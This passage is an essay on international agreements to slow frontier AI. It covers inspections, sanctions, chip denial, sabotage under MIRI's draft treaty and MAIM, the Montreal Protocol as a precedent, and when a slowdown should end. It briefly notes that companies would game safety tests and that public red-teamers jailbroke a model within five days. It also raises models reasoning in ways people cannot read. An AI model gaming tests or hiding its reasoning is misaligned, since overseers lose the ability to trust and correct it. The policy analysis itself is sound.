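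An AI agreement without inspections would probably work better at first than the ban on biological weapons, because a 51 MW data centre is harder to disguise than a weapons program that can look like a vaccine factory. That advantage would shrink as the number of chips needed fell. Pasechnik's defection also supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it came more than a decade after the violations began, and an AI agreement would need to detect violations much sooner.

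### What a regulator needs and what a rival needs

A domestic regulator can use much simpler tools than a foreign government because courts and police can enforce its demands. It can put auditors inside a company, demand electricity bills and sales records, and protect employees who report violations, and executives who lie may go to prison. The AI Futures Project suggests that software checks such as attestation could supplement these measures, since a company would probably have to tamper with its own data centre to defeat them.

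None of this would reassure a rival state. If the Chinese government ordered a violation, Chinese police would not investigate it, and an employee who wanted to report it might have to flee the country. The same would be true of a secret American project that the president had authorized. Each side would want its own access to production records, sealed equipment that its engineers had examined, and intelligence that did not depend on the other's cooperation. The AI Futures Project recommends developing network taps and inference-only retrofits now, and preventing a large stock of undeclared chips from building up before any agreement starts.

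Until those tools are ready, governments might have to switch off most of their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for known sites, but it would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

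## Responding to violations and ending a slowdown

A government that suspects a rival of breaking an agreement could respond in six main ways:

| Response | Who can decide | How long it takes | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member | About five days | A guilty government hides the evidence |
| Challenge inspection | The agreement's council | Days to weeks | A refusal looks like guilt |
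| Sanctions | Each government, or the UN Security Council | Days to impose, often years to work | Trade retaliation |
| Denial of chips | Countries in the chip supply chain | Weeks to months for new chips | Wider trade conflict |
| Resuming development | Each government, for its own companies | Perhaps one or two months | The agreement collapses into a race |
| Sabotage or force | Each country's leaders | Hours for a strike, often years to prepare a cyberattack | War |

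### Consultation and inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Asking could clear up an innocent mistake, such as an unregistered data centre, but it also alerts a guilty government, which could then move chips or delete records. Intelligence agencies may therefore want to watch the site before diplomats ask about it.

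If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining country can request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both countries must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The council approves inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement could copy that rule, although a determined government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

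### Sanctions, chips and restarting

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Governments can announce sanctions in days, but sanctions rarely change a determined country's policy quickly. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to the main limits on the program until July 2015. Large economies can also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths during a tariff dispute with the United States.

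The countries that make or design AI chips could stop supplying them to a country that breaks the agreement, and the United States already has export laws for this. But a secret project could continue with the chips it already had. Shutting chips off remotely would be faster. MIRI's draft treaty mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and hardware locks that would stop a chip unless several countries kept renewing its permission to run. Neither would affect hidden chips that lacked these mechanisms, and a false alarm could cut off AI services that hospitals and banks rely on.

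A government could also let its own companies resume frontier development. It would not need its rival's permission and would be less likely to fall behind, but if the suspected violation was a false alarm, resuming could end a working agreement. A partial restart, for example at half the old level of research compute, might leave room to negotiate if the rival could verify that it was partial.

### Sabotage and force

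MIRI's draft treaty allows attacks as a last resort. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It has to announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

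The draft describes this as self-defense under the UN Charter, but many governments would disagree, because the Charter refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, but China and the United States both have them, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. A strike on a data centre in either country could therefore lead to nuclear war, and a treaty's promise not to retaliate would offer little protection.

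### Using a six-month response window

Suppose the United States and China are both pausing, and China secretly resumes training. The United States has a response window of 180 days, roughly the figure in Gan's example for 23 months into a pause. The window opens when the secret training begins, so some of it passes before anyone in Washington notices. An informant reports the training on day 60, and officials confirm part of the report with power data.

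| Step | Days needed | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The advance goes unnoticed | 60 | 60 |
| Confirming: China explains itself | 5 | 65 |
| Confirming: the council considers an inspection | 7 | 72 |
| Confirming: inspectors get access and examine the site | 15 | 87 |
| Deciding: the president consults advisers and allies | 14 | 101 |
| Acting: American companies restart development | 60 | 161 |

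The five days for an explanation and one day for access come from MIRI's draft, and the other figures are assumptions. The United States finishes with 19 days to spare, so the evidence could have arrived as late as day 79, or day 109 if companies could restart in one month instead of two.

The president also has to decide how certain to be. In Gan's example, a race is worth 1.0 to the United States. Continuing to wait is worth 2.5 if China is complying and 0.6 if it is cheating. If p is the probability that China is cheating, then:

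value of waiting = 2.5 − 1.9p

Restarting becomes the better choice once p, the probability that China is cheating, passes about 79%. Suppose the first evidence makes the president 60% confident that China is cheating, and China then blocks the inspection. If a cheating government would block an inspection 90% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, the president's confidence should rise to 87%. But if an honest government would block half of all inspections to protect its secrets, it should rise only to 73%, which is not enough to justify a restart.

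American companies could save time by preparing to restart while inspectors were still working. China might see the preparations as a violation, though, so the two governments would need to agree in advance on which preparations each side could make.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Even without a treaty, governments could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, predicted that powerful countries would do this to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power through superintelligence. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and proposed ways to make it more stable.

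MAIM differs from the enforcement terms in MIRI's draft in several ways:

| | MIRI's draft treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breaking agreed limits on chips, training or research | A project that threatens a rival, especially one with fully automated AI research |
| First response | Consultation and inspection | Warnings, then small-scale sabotage |
| Who judges | The council, although a member can act first | Each country for itself |
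| Retaliation | Members promise not to retaliate | No binding promise |
| Needed to begin | A treaty | The ability to spy on and damage a rival's projects |

Critics doubt that countries would know which actions would provoke an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an obvious trigger. Automation of AI research increases gradually, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The final stage might also go too quickly for a rival to respond.

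Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years to act once AI research is fully automated. They also think vague threats can work. For example, nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

Another objection is that sabotage might delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can reload a saved copy of a damaged model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is useful in itself, and argue that a country would have to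 divert money and staff from research to protect its data centres.

Sabotage also depends on AI projects having limited security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage. This conflicts with American companies' need for better security to stop China from stealing their models.

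Threats might also fail because the stakes are high. A country that believes superintelligence will decide who dominates the world may accept a high risk of sabotage, especially if stopping would mean losing the project anyway. Its rival might then have to threaten wider attacks. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a country that cannot disrupt the leader through cyberattacks or sabotage may see few ways to survive except military force.

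Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence, which they think would provoke attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a prediction but a weaker one of MAIM as a policy, because open threats could still make war more likely than efforts at mutual restraint would. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that rivals have less reason to attack.

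In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely sabotage is to work, using the example of an American lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give sabotage about a 25% chance of working. The estimates are personal judgements, but they suggest that a president should not count on threats alone to slow a race.

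### Countries that never join

Even if the United States and China kept their agreement, another country could eventually overtake them. MIRI's draft estimates that the next closest country would take a couple of years to catch up. Under the draft, members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on them. Countries that joined could keep using their chips under supervision and might also receive security guarantees. The draft's rules on force also cover non-members, so staying out would not protect a country from attack.

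The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also combined penalties with rewards. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on products containing CFCs, so a country that stayed out could lose both suppliers and customers. A non-member that proved it was meeting the same limits could keep trading.

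Developing countries received ten extra years to meet the main limits. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to help these countries pay for the change. Its budget was $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs to the treaty.

Trade limits could be even stronger for AI chips than for CFCs, because several developing countries could make their own CFCs but very few countries can produce advanced chips. A fund for AI could offer cheap access to existing models or to chips in supervised data centres, and members could cut off that access if a country broke the rules.

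The rewards would have to be much larger, though. A refrigerator company could switch to another chemical and still sell refrigerators, but a country that gave up frontier AI would have no substitute for the military or economic power it might have gained.

The Montreal Protocol could also tolerate some cheating. Smugglers sold large amounts of CFCs in the 1990s, but the ozone layer is recovering anyway. A single hidden AI project could do irreversible damage, and the number of chips it would need keeps falling. So even if trade limits and payments could bring in most countries, members would still need a way to find and stop the last few.

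### Deciding when a slowdown should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a good condition for ending limits on AI depends on the danger that led governments to adopt them. If governments fear losing control of AI, better alignment methods might be enough. If they fear mass unemployment, they would also need a way to support people who lose their jobs. If China joined mainly to avoid falling behind, solving alignment might make it more afraid of ending the limits, because the United States could then race with less risk to itself.

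Governments have four main ways to decide when to relax or end the limits:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Easy to verify | AI may still be dangerous on that date | The START nuclear treaty had a 15-year term |
| Safety test | Depends on the danger itself | Hard to design, and companies will try to game it | None in the treaties Finke surveyed |
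| Vote | Can take new evidence into account | Members may block a safe restart or approve a dangerous one | Members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 |
| Withdrawal | A country can respond if an outsider races ahead | One departure can end the agreement | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |

If a slowdown had a fixed end date, companies could prepare for it, just as they could for an expected change of president. Ending the slowdown when models pass safety tests avoids that problem, but the tests can give false confidence. In one example from Finke, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

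MIRI's draft has no end date. Its council could change the terms by consensus, and a review conference would be held every three years. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and wide agreement among experts that the methods work. Requiring consensus makes a reckless restart less likely, but it would also let any council member block a safe one.

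Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could end the limits or extend them for two years. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also committed countries to research before they agreed on specific measures, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime. Finke would start with limits in place because AI is advancing so quickly. Five years may still be too long, since in Gan's examples it is hard to make any agreement hold for that long.

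Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. An outsider that began building such a data centre would have little chance to get ahead before members could respond. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms would protect the remaining members better if the country obeyed them, but they would give a government that wanted to race a strong reason to cheat instead of announcing its departure.

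### The danger of a sudden restart

Ending a slowdown could be dangerous, even on a well-chosen date, if companies had accumulated a huge amount of compute by then. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how large this problem could become under Plan A. That plan would restrict software progress from about 2030 while total compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

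The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase would therefore make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. With Gan's stronger diminishing returns, the speed-ups would be 10-fold and 100-fold, so the explosion would still take only five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040.

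Better algorithms would add to the danger. Plan A would let researchers publish new techniques even if governments judged them too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each might decide to go first because it feared that another was about to start one.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

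Plan A proposes destroying the chips built since the deal if the deal collapses. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the aim is to return countries roughly to where they were before the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada, so each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

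Forethought doubts that this would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion took less than a day, taking even a few days to confirm a violation would be too slow. The violating country could also disable the shut-off system, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the chips.

A more basic problem is that the injured country might decide not to act. Fear of retaliation deters countries from nuclear attack, but here it could protect a cheater. If China destroyed American data centres in response to an American violation, the United States would destroy China's, so China might prefer to keep its chips and join the race.

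China would also have the most to lose. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Both would keep some chips in storage, but in proportion to their shares before the deal, when China had 8% and the United States 80%. After the mutual destruction of data centres, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Both countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centres, and by then these could make up much of their economies.

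Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could cause enormous damage before anyone could intervene. It would also conflict with the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. *AI 2040*, a critique of Plan A, faults the plan more broadly for setting up this standoff with almost no rules for how the governments would make decisions.

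Governments could instead avoid the build-up by halting the construction of AI chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. One online commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan estimated that heavy limits on compute alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. But better software could leak to secret projects, and more efficient models might reason in ways that people could not read. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first because governments could allow more later but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy working data centres.
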